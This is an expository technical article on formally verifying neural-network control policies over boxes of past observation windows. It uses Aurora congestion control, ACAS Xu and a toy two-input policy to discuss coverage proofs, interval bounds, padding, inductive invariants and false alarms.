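# Verifying learned policies over ranges of past inputs: coverage, false alarms and the exclusion of rare histories

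## Policies that read a history, and what a verifier is asked

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the function that chooses a system's next action from what the system has observed. Many policies are now neural networks, trained for tasks such as driving a vehicle or scheduling work on a computing cluster. A trained network contains no rules that a person can read and check, and testing does not show what it does on untested inputs. Formal verification can cover those inputs. A program called a verifier takes the network and a set of inputs, usually infinite, and tries to prove that no input in the set leads to a forbidden output. Many policies read several recent observations at each decision, so each input is a short history, and how useful a proof is depends on which histories the set contains.

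### The window

A policy reads a history because one observation rarely reveals the state of its environment. In Internet congestion control, for example, many senders share the same links, and each has to decide how fast to transmit. Sending too fast fills queues and loses packets, while sending too slowly wastes capacity. A sender cannot see how much capacity a link has or who else is using it, and receives only acknowledgements of the packets that arrived. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network called Aurora for this task. They class the problem as partially observable, meaning that the sender's observation does not determine the true state.

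Some packet loss comes from overloading the link, and some has nothing to do with load, for instance when a phone passes from one base station to another. The two can look identical in a single measurement, but several measurements can distinguish them because only overload losses grow as the sender speeds up. Jay and colleagues also compared policies that read between one and ten past measurements. Policies that read two eventually matched those that read ten, while policies that read one did not reach a comparable result in the training time allowed. The comparison used only three trained models per setting, so it is weak evidence about the best history length, but going from one measurement to two clearly mattered.

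Aurora divides time into intervals and holds the sending rate fixed within each. Every interval yields three statistics:

- the latency gradient, which is the rate at which packet delay is rising or falling;
- the latency ratio, the interval's mean delay divided by the smallest mean delay in any interval of the connection so far;
- the sending ratio, the number of packets sent divided by the number acknowledged.

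Neither ratio falls below 1, and a sending ratio of 2 means half the packets went unacknowledged. Jay and colleagues preferred ratios to raw milliseconds because raw delays vary between links for reasons irrelevant to the decision.

The policy's window consists of the last k observations. In the standard version of Aurora, k is 10 and each observation contains three statistics, so the policy has 30 inputs. After each decision, the newest observation enters the window and the oldest drops out, so a window holding intervals 1 to 10 is followed by one holding intervals 2 to 11. Each measurement therefore appears in ten successive windows, moving one place back each time.

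Aurora's network outputs a single number, a, which changes the sending rate. When a is positive, Aurora multiplies the rate by 1 + 0.025a; when a is negative, it divides the rate by 1 − 0.025a. An output of 1 raises the rate by 2.5 per cent, and an output of −1 reverses that increase. Most requirements on Aurora concern the sign of a, because the sign alone determines whether the rate rises or falls.

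Aurora remains a reference point for learned congestion control. *Fair-Aurora* (2026), which compares ways to make such controllers share a link fairly, reports that Aurora used 93 per cent of a link of varying capacity, nearly 30 percentage points more than CUBIC, the default method in Linux. The published proofs, however, concern networks similar to the original rather than the original itself. Jay and colleagues' original network had two hidden layers, of 32 and 16 neurons, with the smooth tanh function at each neuron. In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) used a verifier that could not handle tanh, so they replaced tanh with the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, z). They then retrained the network and got similar rewards. In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) report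 a network with one hidden layer of 48 ReLU neurons.

### The query and its possible answers

A verification query consists of a network N, a condition P on its input and a condition Q on its output. The verifier looks for an input x such that P(x) and Q(N(x)) both hold. By convention, Q describes the opposite of what the engineer wants, so the engineer hopes the verifier finds no such input.

One requirement is that Aurora should not slow down when the network is in excellent condition. With the ranges that Eliyahu and colleagues chose for "excellent", P holds when all ten latency gradients are between −0.01 and 0.01, all ten latency ratios are between 1.00 and 1.01, and all ten sending ratios equal 1. Q holds when the output is below 0. An input that satisfies both is a history of low delay and no loss after which Aurora would cut its rate.

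This is a stepwise property because it concerns the single action that the policy picks for a given window. A run-level property, such as "the rate eventually goes up if conditions stay excellent", concerns the whole sequence of observations and actions that the policy and environment produce together. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls stepwise verification the most mature part of the field, but warns that small errors that are harmless at every step can add up to an unsafe run.

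A query can end in a proof that no input allowed by P produces an output in Q. The literature calls this answer UNSAT, because no input meets both conditions. A query can also end in a refutation (SAT), which comes with a concrete input that meets both. Anyone can check a refutation by running the network on that input. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers of the field's annual competition do this when two tools disagree, and the tool that claims a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. A valid counterexample shows how the network behaves on that input, but not whether a running system would ever give the network that input.

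The verifier may also stop without an answer. The verification problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and in the worst case the known exact methods take time that grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so in practice every query has a time limit. Eliyahu and colleagues gave up on some of their Aurora queries after 24 hours. Faster methods compute approximate bounds, which can be too coarse to settle a query. In the main track of the 2026 competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 queries. SuperSimple, which a competitor built to be as plain as possible, settled 1,551. It tries a standard search for counterexamples, then one family of bounds, and answers "unknown" if both fail. An undecided result therefore depends partly on the tool and the time allowed, and it is not evidence for or against the property.

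A "proved" answer is useful only if the verifier is sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved. Even when a method is mathematically sound, the program that implements it can have bugs. The competition therefore penalises wrong answers heavily. A correct answer earns 10 points, an undecided query earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 150. Of the thirteen tools entered in 2026, eight had at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample, ranging from one case for α,β-CROWN to 955 for Agate. Agate's developer attributed part of its poor result to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The tally is only a rough measure of soundness because it combines false proofs with faulty counterexamples. One entrant, SobolBox, is unsound by design because it estimates a network's output range by sampling and optimisation. Its developer describes the resulting "proofs"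 as high-confidence but unsound.

Rounding is a subtler problem. Verifiers usually treat the network as a function on real numbers, but a deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, where the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions, which parallel hardware can change. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that this makes the deployed network a different mathematical object. It also argues that an attacker could build in behaviour that appears only in a particular computing environment, which a proof about the real-valued function would miss. Ordinary rounding is a small concern unless the policy's output comes very close to the forbidden region.

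### Boxes and interval bounds

The simplest useful form of P gives each input a range, with a lower and an upper bound. The windows whose entries all lie within their ranges, in any combination, form a box. With two inputs the box is a rectangle, and with Aurora's 30 it has 30 dimensions. If every observation in a run stays within its range, every window of that run lies in the box. P can also describe more complex sets. The second version of VNN-LIB, the competition's specification language, came out in 2026 and can express linear constraints that involve several inputs at once, which the first version could not.

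A box holds infinitely many windows, so no verifier can try them one by one. A verifier can instead bound the network's outputs over the whole box at once. Interval bound propagation, which needs the least computation of the methods that do this, keeps a lower and an upper bound for every neuron and updates them layer by layer. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) report in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that it takes about as much computation as two ordinary evaluations of the network.

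Suppose a layer computes Wz + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b a vector of constants, and each entry of z lies between known bounds l and u. These bounds have centre μ = (l + u)/2 and radius r = (u − l)/2. The bounds on the layer's output have centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r, where |W| is W with every minus sign removed, because a negative weight reverses an interval but scales its width by as much as a positive weight of the same size. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two ends of the interval gives the bounds on its output.

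Amir and colleagues give an example network small enough to do this by hand. It has two inputs, p and q, and two hidden neurons that first compute

g = 2p + 5q + 1 and h = −4p + q − 2.

Each then passes through a ReLU, and the output is y = 3·ReLU(g) − ReLU(h). Let p and q both range over [−1, 1], so that each has centre 0 and radius 1. Then g has centre 1 and radius 2 + 5 = 7, which gives the interval [−6, 8], and h has centre −2 and radius 4 + 1 = 5, which gives [−7, 3]. The ReLUs cut off the negative parts and leave [0, 8] and [0, 3]. For every input in the box, the output is therefore at least 3·0 − 3 = −3 and at most 3·8 − 0 = 24.

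Combining interval bounds with trial inputs can prove a requirement on y, refute it or leave it undecided. The requirement y ≥ −4 is proved, since the lower bound is −3. The requirement y ≥ 0 is refuted by the trial input p = −1, q = 0, where the two ReLUs give 0 and 2 and the output is −2. The interval calculation alone could not refute it, because a lower bound of −3 allows a violation but doesn't establish that one occurs. The requirement y ≥ −2.5 is true, because the lowest output the network can give is −2.2, at p = −1, q = 0.2. The method leaves this requirement undecided, because no trial input can refute it and the bound of −3 is too low to prove it.

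The gap between −3 and −2.2 is relaxation error, the difference between the bounds a verifier computes and the outputs the network can give. It arises because the method bounds each neuron separately and so ignores that g and h depend on the same two inputs. An output of −3 would need h at its maximum of 3 while g is at or below 0, but h reaches 3 only at p = −1, q = 1, where g is 4 and the output is 9. The computed interval is an over-approximation, and the method is sound because this interval always contains every output the network can give, and perhaps some it cannot.

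A proof therefore requires that the computed output set not overlap Q. Under the formal definition in the survey by Marzari and colleagues, a violation occurs exactly when the computed set lies wholly inside the unsafe outputs. That condition guarantees a violation if the set of inputs is non-empty, but it misses networks that violate the property on only a few inputs.

Much of the error arises at unstable neurons, such as g and h, whose intervals include both negative and positive values, so the ReLU may be on or off. Stronger verifiers focus on these neurons. α,β-CROWN, for example, tracks linear relations instead of bare intervals and divides hard queries into cases. The plain interval method is still important for training networks that are easy to verify. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as the core of all the recent leading methods for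 that purpose.

### A policy with two inputs

The difference between a set of ranges and the histories a system can produce is easiest to see in a policy much smaller than Aurora. The toy policy takes two successive readings from one sensor, an older reading x1 and a newer reading x2, each between 0 and 1. Its action is

u = 0.3 + x2 − x1,

and the requirement is u ≥ 0. One can think of u as the opening of a valve, which cannot be less than shut. If the reading falls from 0.5 to 0.4, for example, the policy sets u to 0.2. The window shifts as Aurora's does: after each decision x2 takes the place of x1, and a fresh reading becomes the new x2.

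In the query, N is the formula for u, P is the box in which x1 and x2 each lie in [0, 1], and Q is u < 0. In the environment, the sensor's reading also changes by at most 0.2 per step, so x1 and x2 never differ by more than 0.2. The query omits this rule because it links the two inputs, and a box can only bound each input separately.

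## Setting the ranges and showing that they cover every run

A query over a box concerns one decision, but its answer can apply to every decision that a system makes over years of use. The argument for this is short, but its premises are harder to establish because they concern the whole deployed system, and a verifier examines only the network.

### The coverage claim

Let w be a window, N(w) the action that the policy chooses for it, B a box, and A the set of acceptable actions. The claim rests on two premises:

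- containment: every reachable window lies in B;
- acceptance: N(w) is in A for every window w in B.

If containment and acceptance both hold, every action in every run is acceptable. The window at any step of any run is reachable because the run produced it, so it lies in B by containment. The action at that step is then in A by acceptance.

Containment holds, as the previous section noted, if every single observation stays within its range.

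The proof covers every action in a run of any length, and it doesn't use a model of the environment. Its conclusion holds as long as the measurements stay in range, even if other senders come and go on Aurora's links, routes change, or an adversary chooses each measurement after seeing Aurora's last action.

Checking a sequence of decisions directly takes far more computation than the coverage argument, which needs only one copy of the network. A verifier that follows the policy through t decisions has to analyze t copies at once. Eliyahu and colleagues point out that, for a network with n neurons, this raises the worst-case computation from about 2ⁿ to about 2ᵗⁿ. However, the coverage argument requires acceptance to hold even for windows that no run produces.

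Containment is easy to show for the toy policy because both readings lie between 0 and 1, so every window lies in the unit square. Acceptance fails for the requirement u ≥ 0 because the lowest action on the square is −0.7, at the window (1, 0). Both premises hold for the weaker requirement u ≥ −0.7, so the policy's output stays at or above −0.7 in every run.

A verifier that computes output bounds proves that every window in the box leads to an acceptable output if the computed set contains no unacceptable ones. If the whole set is unacceptable, every window in the box leads to a violation, including the reachable ones, so the result does not depend on impossible histories. This is the survey's condition for a violation in the second definition by Marzari and colleagues.

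When the computed set is partly safe and partly unsafe, the bounds neither prove nor disprove the property. The network with two hidden neurons from the previous section has a computed lower bound of −3 and a true minimum of −2.2. It satisfies y ≥ −2.5 and violates y ≥ −2, but the computed interval is the same and partly unsafe in both cases. Read literally, the survey's second definition would count neither case as a violation, which conflicts with its first definition, where a single violating input is enough. The sensible reading is the one in the survey's surrounding text, which treats such bounds as too coarse to certify or refute a property and recommends splitting the inputs into smaller regions.

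Containment matters when the ranges are meant to describe everything the system can meet. Many published queries instead use ranges to express a condition, such as "excellent" network conditions in the Aurora query. A proof over those ranges means that Aurora does not slow down whenever the last ten measurements all lie within them. Runs may enter and leave the ranges, and the proof applies at the steps when they are inside. The engineer then has to judge whether the ranges capture the intended condition. A latency gradient of 0.011, for example, falls outside the range for excellent conditions, though few network engineers would say that the conditions had changed. Eliyahu and colleagues admit that their constants are "fairly ad hoc" and suggest repeating the query with different constants or searching automatically for the conditions under which the property holds.

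### Keeping observations in range

Some bounds follow from how a quantity is defined. An angle, for example, can always be written as a value between −π and π. But a definition often gives only one end of the range. Aurora's latency ratio is never below 1, but its definition sets no upper limit. The sending ratio is undefined for an interval in which no acknowledgement arrives, because computing it would require dividing by zero, so the software has to record something in its place.

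Hardware can set firm upper and lower limits on an input. An eight-bit converter returns one of 256 values whatever happens to the sensor. Limits based on the measured quantity are weaker, because a faulty thermometer can report a temperature that the room could never reach.

Where no firm limit exists, the deployed code can impose one by clipping, which replaces any value outside the range with the nearest bound before it enters the window. This guarantees containment in any environment. However, if the upper bound on a latency ratio is 10, the policy receives the same input for a ratio of 500 as for a ratio of 10. Clipping does not affect a proven requirement on the action alone, such as u ≥ 0, but a requirement that relates the action to the observation now applies to the clipped observation, which may be far from the real one.

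Another option is to apply a fixed rule outside the range. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, has a prototype in which 45 small neural networks replace a large lookup table. The networks choose turns only when another aircraft is within 60,760 feet. Beyond that distance, the system always outputs "clear of conflict", which means no turn. The rule guarantees that the networks' distance input stays within range, but someone has to check separately that ordering no turn is right beyond it.

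Nothing forces a system's inputs to stay within ranges taken from training. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) takes its operating conditions from the ranges on which the networks were trained, including a speed of 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the aircraft that carries the system. An aircraft flying at 90 feet per second is outside that range, so a proof over these ranges does not apply to it.

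Ranges taken from logged data are weaker still, because a sample seldom contains the smallest and largest possible values. Suppose an engineer logs n values of one measurement, uses their minimum and maximum as the range, and then deploys the system for another n measurements. If all 2n values are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, the largest is equally likely to occur during logging or deployment, and so is the smallest. The chance that at least one deployed value falls outside the range is therefore about three in four. Real measurements are not independent, and deployment conditions usually differ from training conditions. Eliyahu and colleagues stress this difference for congestion controllers, which developers train on synthetic networks and then expect to work on real ones.

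Another common practice is to set ranges without requiring them to contain every run. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that a specification should ideally cover just the inputs a network will meet in operation. People usually can't define that set exactly, so most specifications approximate it with small regions around each training example. A proof over those regions shows that the network behaves well near its training data, but it leaves out any reachable window that resembles no training example, and such windows are a main reason to verify the policy.

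An engineer who cannot guarantee that observations will stay within a range can still use a run-time monitor, discussed in a later section, to detect when one leaves it.

### Inputs and memory outside the window

The notation N(w) assumes that the action depends only on the window, but many policies take other inputs too. Pensieve, a learned controller that picks the quality of streamed video, uses past download times and throughputs. It also uses the quality of the last piece of video, the seconds of video in the player's buffer, the available sizes of the next piece, and the number of pieces left. Coverage extends to such a policy if the box gives each of these inputs a range that holds in deployment. If the query fixes an input, the claim covers only that value. Eliyahu and colleagues' verifier could not express how Pensieve's download times and throughputs depend on each other, so they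 fixed one of the dependent quantities.

At each step, ACAS Xu selects one of 45 networks based on the previous advice to the pilot or autopilot, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude, which has nine settings. A proof about one network covers only the steps that use that network. Covering every run therefore requires a proof for each network, or for five of them if the aircraft stay at the same altitude.

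Memory in the environment does not break coverage. For example, Aurora's latency ratio depends on the smallest delay since the connection began, which may have left the window long ago. That delay affects the action only through the ratio, and the range bounds the ratio whatever the delay was. Coverage fails when stored information reaches the action by a route that the query omits, such as a counter in the control code or the hidden state of a recurrent network. Recurrent networks need separate treatment, which comes later.

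A system's action can also depend on randomness and hand-written rules applied after the network. Pensieve's original network outputs a probability for each video quality, but Eliyahu and colleagues verified a variant that always picks the most probable one. A deployed version that samples from these probabilities will sometimes pick a quality with a probability of 1 per cent, and a proof about the most probable choice does not rule that out. Some of the systems they studied contain checks that override the network in certain situations. N has to include those checks for the proof to apply to the system's actions.

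### The network that runs

Coverage also assumes that the network in the proof is the one in use. Engineers usually train a network in one library, convert it to ONNX, a common file format for neural networks, and verify the converted file. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that most publications assume, without saying so, that the proof also holds for the original network. The conversion is often manual, and nobody proves it correct. The software that runs the network may also merge layers or switch between algorithms for the same operation.

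It helps to tie the proof to a particular network file. The specification language Vehicle (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) stores a hash, or short fingerprint, of the verified network's file. If someone retrains the network, the hash no longer matches and the proof no longer passes its check.

Units can also cause errors. Networks usually read rescaled values, so the ranges must be rescaled in the same way. Daggitt and colleagues describe a simulated car whose controller reads its distance in metres from the centre of the road. The code converts a reading x to (x + 4)/8, so readings from −4 to 4 become values from 0 to 1, and a range of −3.25 to 3.25 metres becomes 0.09375 to 0.90625. The Vehicle tool does this conversion automatically. If the deployed code divided by 10 instead of 8, a reading of −3.25 would enter the network as 0.075, outside the verified range. Most other readings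 would stay inside the range but represent the wrong position, which is harder to notice.

The two networks can also differ in their arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that rounding differences are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that standard verifiers produce. *No Soundness in the Real World* warns of sabotage, and one of its doctored image classifiers scores 98.11 per cent at one numerical precision and 0.11 per cent at another. A margin is enough for ordinary rounding. Proving u ≥ 0.001 guarantees u ≥ 0 in deployment, provided that someone has shown the rounding error to be below 0.001. Integer arithmetic removes the dependence on the order of additions, but it needs different verification methods. One could also verify the program code, but Cordeiro and colleagues report that existing software verifiers scale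 poorly to neural networks.

### Padding and lost readings

At the start of a run there are fewer than k observations, so the software has to fill the rest of the window. When Pensieve has downloaded a single piece of video, all older entries in its history are 0. A download time of zero seconds is physically impossible, so a box built from physical reasoning would leave out the windows at the start of every video. If a version of Aurora padded its history with zeros, its first nine windows would contain latency ratios below 1, and a proof that assumed ratios of at least 1 would not cover the start of any connection. Padding with ones would avoid this.

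Lost readings can do the same at any time. In the toy system, successive readings differ by at most 0.2, so an engineer might replace the unit square with only the windows that obey this limit. On that smaller set, u is at least 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so the requirement u ≥ 0 holds. Suppose the sensor reports 0.9, the next reading is lost, and the software records it as 0. The policy then receives the window (0.9, 0) and outputs u = −0.6. A query over the unit square includes this window, but a query over the smaller set excludes it, so the verifier correctly proves the requirement for the smaller set and misses the violation.

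Repeating the last reading also breaks the limit, although it looks safer. If the true readings are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 and the middle one goes missing, the software records 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. The window (0.9, 0.9) gives a harmless 0.3, but the next window, (0.9, 0.5), has two steps of change between its entries and gives −0.1. If two readings in a row never go missing, the limit for recorded readings is 0.4, and the requirement is false under that limit.

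A designer can instead add an input that is 1 when a reading is missing and 0 otherwise. A box that includes both values also includes everything between them, such as 0.5, which is meaningless. Cordeiro and colleagues note that a query can restrict the input to exactly 0 or 1, but each such either/or condition sharply increases the computation needed for verification.

Recorded values can also jump when nothing is missing. In one of the ACAS Xu collisions that Bak and Tran found, the angle to the intruder jumped from −π to π, which represent the same direction. The advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, and they consider the jump a strong candidate for its cause. The angle stayed within its range, but a query that assumed small changes between successive angles would have excluded that step.

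### Acceptable actions and safe runs

If every premise holds, coverage shows that each action is acceptable, but whether the runs are safe depends on what "acceptable" means. For example, a rule might let a car move at most half a metre sideways per step. A car that starts 3 metres from the edge of the road and drifts half a metre towards it at every step obeys the rule, but has left the road after seven steps. A stepwise property like this rule therefore doesn't guarantee a run-level property like staying on the road.

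The same gap appears in ACAS Xu, a realistic system. One of its best-known stepwise requirements is to order a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran instead examined complete encounters, generously assuming perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flies straight. They worked backwards from collisions, one second at a time, computing which situations could have led there. To make this manageable, they analysed a version of the system that rounds its inputs to a grid, then checked each collision by replaying it on the original networks. The search usually took less than a minute to find a collision that the original networks also produced.

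In one of these encounters, the system reasonably orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but its own aircraft is too slow to get clear and the two collide. In another, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system steers it back. Random testing finds such cases only occasionally. Among 1.5 million simulated encounters at constant altitude, about 17 on average ended in a collision. Bak and Tran proved that the rounded version is safe if its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 3.7 million cases and 32 minutes. For speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they again found a collision.

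Nobody can tell which turns are safe by looking at the network alone. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) notes that a designer who writes requirements by hand needs a model of how the aircraft responds to decide which outputs are safe.

Marzari and colleagues include this distinction in their classification of verification methods, which has three axes: whether a method is formal or probabilistic, whether it is stepwise or multi-step, and how strong its guarantee is. For example, a method may be sound only, or sound and also able to prove every true property. Stepwise methods examine one evaluation of the policy and need no model of the environment, so they can use general-purpose network verifiers. Multi-step methods examine the policy and the environment together over time. Only three entries in the survey's table of methods are multi-step,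 and Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for comparing them.

The coverage claim links a query about a single step to a conclusion about every step of every run. That conclusion is enough for a requirement such as "never command more than the motor can take". Proving "never collide" also requires an argument about how the state of the system changes.

### Inductive invariants

A direct way to include the environment is to compute which states the system can reach. A program starts from the set of possible initial states, computes a set containing every state reachable after one step, then after two, and so on, and checks that none of these sets contains an unsafe state. Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021) do this in *OVERT* for systems whose physics involves functions such as sines and exponentials, which they replace with piecewise linear upper and lower bounds. Every real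 behaviour stays within the bounds, so a proof for the simplified system also holds for the original model. They warn that a model fitted to data gives no such assurance, because its values may be above or below the true ones.

These computed sets grow looser at each step because each over-approximation is the starting point for the next. Sidrane and colleagues reduce the effect by keeping formulas across several steps instead of computing a new set each time, but their proofs still cover a fixed number of steps. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a neural controller for drug delivery, explains that such methods cannot provide guarantees of unlimited duration because this error accumulates.

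An inductive invariant avoids the accumulation. It is a set J of system states that meets three conditions:

- every initial state is in J;
- from any state in J, every possible step leads to another state in J;
- no state in J is unsafe.

The run starts in J and no step can leave J, so by induction the run stays in J forever and never becomes unsafe. The state has to include everything that affects the next step, such as position, speed and the policy's window. All three conditions concern at most one step, so the computation needed to check them does not depend on the length of the run.

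The box in a coverage proof is a simple inductive invariant for the window. If all the old entries were in range and the newest observation is too, the shifted window is also in the box. The invariant contains no information about the rest of the system, such as how far away the other aircraft is.

Finding a richer invariant is the hard part. A set that contains only safe states can still fail the second condition if some state in it, perhaps one that never occurs, leads outside the set. Possible remedies are to look for a smaller set or to examine several steps at once, as k-induction does. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) describes discovering invariants automatically as generally undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can succeed in every case.

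For well-understood physical systems, people may have done this work already. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) starts from a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each situation and has been proved to keep any controller that obeys it safe indefinitely. Its method, VerSAILLE, turns the envelope into a stepwise query about the network. If the verifier proves that the network always chooses a permitted action, the indefinite guarantee applies to the network too. Unlike the ACAS Xu requirement, which came from an engineer's judgement, this set of acceptable actions comes from a safety proof. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) extends Vehicle so that similar combined proofs work in four theorem provers, which are programs that check proofs written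 by people. One of its examples proves that a medical device with a neural controller stays safe indefinitely.

### Ranges that depend on the policy

In many systems, the observations stay in range only because the policy behaves well. Aurora can increase delays on a link by sending data too fast, and a car's position readings stay within the width of the road only while the car is on it. The proof then seems circular, because it shows that the policy acts correctly by assuming that its inputs are in range, which itself depends on the policy acting correctly.

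The car that Daggitt and colleagues verified is an example of how to avoid this circularity. The road extends 3 metres to each side of its centre line. A crosswind pushes the car, and the wind speed changes by at most 1 per step. The sensor is wrong by at most 0.25 metres. The controller reads the current and the previous sensor reading and outputs a change in sideways velocity.

Let p be the car's position at each step, e the sensor error, s = p + e the reading, c the controller's output and g the change in wind speed. In the model, the next position is

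pₜ₊₁ = 2pₜ − pₜ₋₁ + cₜ + gₜ₊₁.

The term 2pₜ − pₜ₋₁ is where the car would be if it moved as far again as in the last step. Replacing each position by the reading minus its error gives

pₜ₊₁ = (cₜ + 2sₜ − sₜ₋₁) − 2eₜ + eₜ₋₁ + gₜ₊₁.

The controller must keep the bracket small. Specifically, the network must keep it strictly between −1.25 and 1.25 whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25. This is a stepwise property over a box with two inputs, and the verifier Marabou can check it with two queries, one for each bound on the bracket.

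The rest is induction. Suppose that the car is on the road at steps t − 1 and t. Its positions are within 3 metres of the centre, so the readings are within 3.25 metres and the requirement applies. The next position is then less than

1.25 + 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 3

metres from the centre, so the car is still on the road, its next reading is again in range, and the argument repeats. To start the induction, the first two positions must be on the road. If the car begins at rest in the middle, in still air, the first gust moves it by at most 1 metre, so they are. Daggitt and colleagues carried out the induction in the theorem prover Agda, using the verifier's result for the network.

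The circular reasoning is sound because it moves forward in time. If the observations are in range up to step t, the action at step t is correct, and that action keeps the observation at step t + 1 in range. The same reasoning within a single step would prove nothing. Suppose the current action is correct if the current observation is in range, and the current observation is in range if the current action is correct. Both statements still hold in a run where the action and the observation go wrong at the same moment. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) addresses the same problem for two controllers, each of which has to meet its guarantee only if the other does. It ensures that neither needs to assume anything about the other's next state, and it checks the first step separately. This use of induction goes back at least to 1981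 work by Misra and Chandy, which *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) cites in its work on verifying network routing.

One can sometimes avoid this circularity by guaranteeing the ranges without relying on the policy. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) uses a proof rule in which one component guarantees the assumption unconditionally and the other relies on it. Clipping the readings would guarantee the ranges unconditionally, but in the car example it would undermine the conclusion, because the calculation above relies on each reading being within 0.25 metres of the true position, and a clipped reading may not be.

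A padded reading can break the same assumption. Suppose the car starts at rest 2 metres from the centre and the software fills in the missing previous reading with 0. That value is well inside the verified range, so the network still meets its requirement. But the error in the starting position is now 2 metres instead of at most 0.25. The bound on the car's position after its second step rises from 3 metres to 4.75, and the proof no longer shows that the car stays on the road.

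## What the wider set of histories buys and costs

The coverage argument requires a policy to behave correctly on a wider set of histories than its runs produce. With this wider set, the engineer needs no model of the environment and the verifier handles only one copy of the network. The drawbacks are false alarms, undecided queries and extra computing time.

### No model, and one copy of the network

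A proof about whole runs needs a rule for what can follow each action. For such a query, Eliyahu and colleagues specify the possible states, the initial states, the transitions between states and the property. They find the transitions the hardest to define. The rule can also be wrong. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, compute the future states of robots, in some cases using a neural network that has learned the robot's physics. They note that their planning guarantees hold for the learned physics, and so do not cover a robot that behaves differently from the model. A proof over a box uses no such model, so it avoids this risk.

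A proof over a box doesn't depend on how often each window occurs, so it still holds when those frequencies change. This matters most for policies that leave their training environment. Statistical guarantees for learned models usually assume that the cases met in use come from the same distribution as the training cases, and Eliyahu and colleagues point out that those guarantees disappear when the two distributions differ significantly.

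Verifying a single decision can take far less computation than verifying a sequence of them. Aurora's network has 48 neurons, so one decision involves about 2⁴⁸, or 3 × 10¹⁴, cases in the worst case. Eight decisions in a row involve 2³⁸⁴, or about 4 × 10¹¹⁵. Verifiers rule out most cases without examining them, but their running times still rise steeply as decisions are added. In one query, Eliyahu and colleagues looked for a loop of windows in which Aurora suffers heavy loss at low delay and never slows down. The query took seconds with up to three copies of the network, minutes with four to six, and hours with seven or eight. With nine or ten copies, it reached the 24-hour limit. A query about a single decision under the same conditions took seconds.

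The two queries also had different answers. The verifier found a window with high, fluctuating loss after which Aurora keeps its rate unchanged for a single decision, but it found no loop with up to eight copies for the longer query. The single-decision query is easier to compute but stricter, since it requires Aurora to slow down at every such window. The longer query requires only that Aurora slow down eventually, which may be all the engineer needs.

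Policies with built-in memory face the same growth. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, explain that unrolling such a policy over time gives an ordinary network whose size grows rapidly with the number of steps. They can instead pass bounds quickly from one step to the next, but these bounds over-approximate and cannot settle every query. They therefore also use a slower exact method. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the exact sets it computes become more complex as the number of unstable neurons rises, which depends partly on the number of steps.

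A policy can behave acceptably in every run and still fail a query, for three reasons. The box may contain windows that no run produces. A query about several decisions may let the environment respond in ways the real environment never would. The verifier's bounds may be wider than the network's true range of outputs. Small examples can isolate each cause.

### Windows that no run produces

The toy policy has no relaxation error. Each input appears only once in its formula, u = 0.3 + x2 − x1, so interval arithmetic over the unit square gives the exact range of u, from −0.7 to 1.3. As the previous section showed, the minimum occurs at the window (1, 0), but u never falls below 0.1 if successive readings differ by at most 0.2. The requirement u ≥ 0 therefore holds in every run without missing readings but fails over the square. A more precise verifier would not change this, because the policy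 does output −0.7 at (1, 0).

The reachable windows form a diagonal band across the square. The two regions outside the band are right-angled triangles with legs of 0.8 and an area of 0.32 each, so the band fills 36 per cent of the square. The action is negative wherever the reading falls by more than 0.3, which happens in a triangle with legs of 0.7 and an area of 0.245. Almost a quarter of the square therefore violates the requirement, and all of these violations are false alarms.

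The reachable share shrinks quickly as the window grows. Suppose a policy takes ten successive readings as input, with the same limit on change. The first reading can be anywhere between 0 and 1, but each later one must be within 0.2 of the one before it, and so lies in an interval no longer than 0.4. The reachable windows therefore fill at most 0.4⁹, or about 0.026 per cent, of the box.

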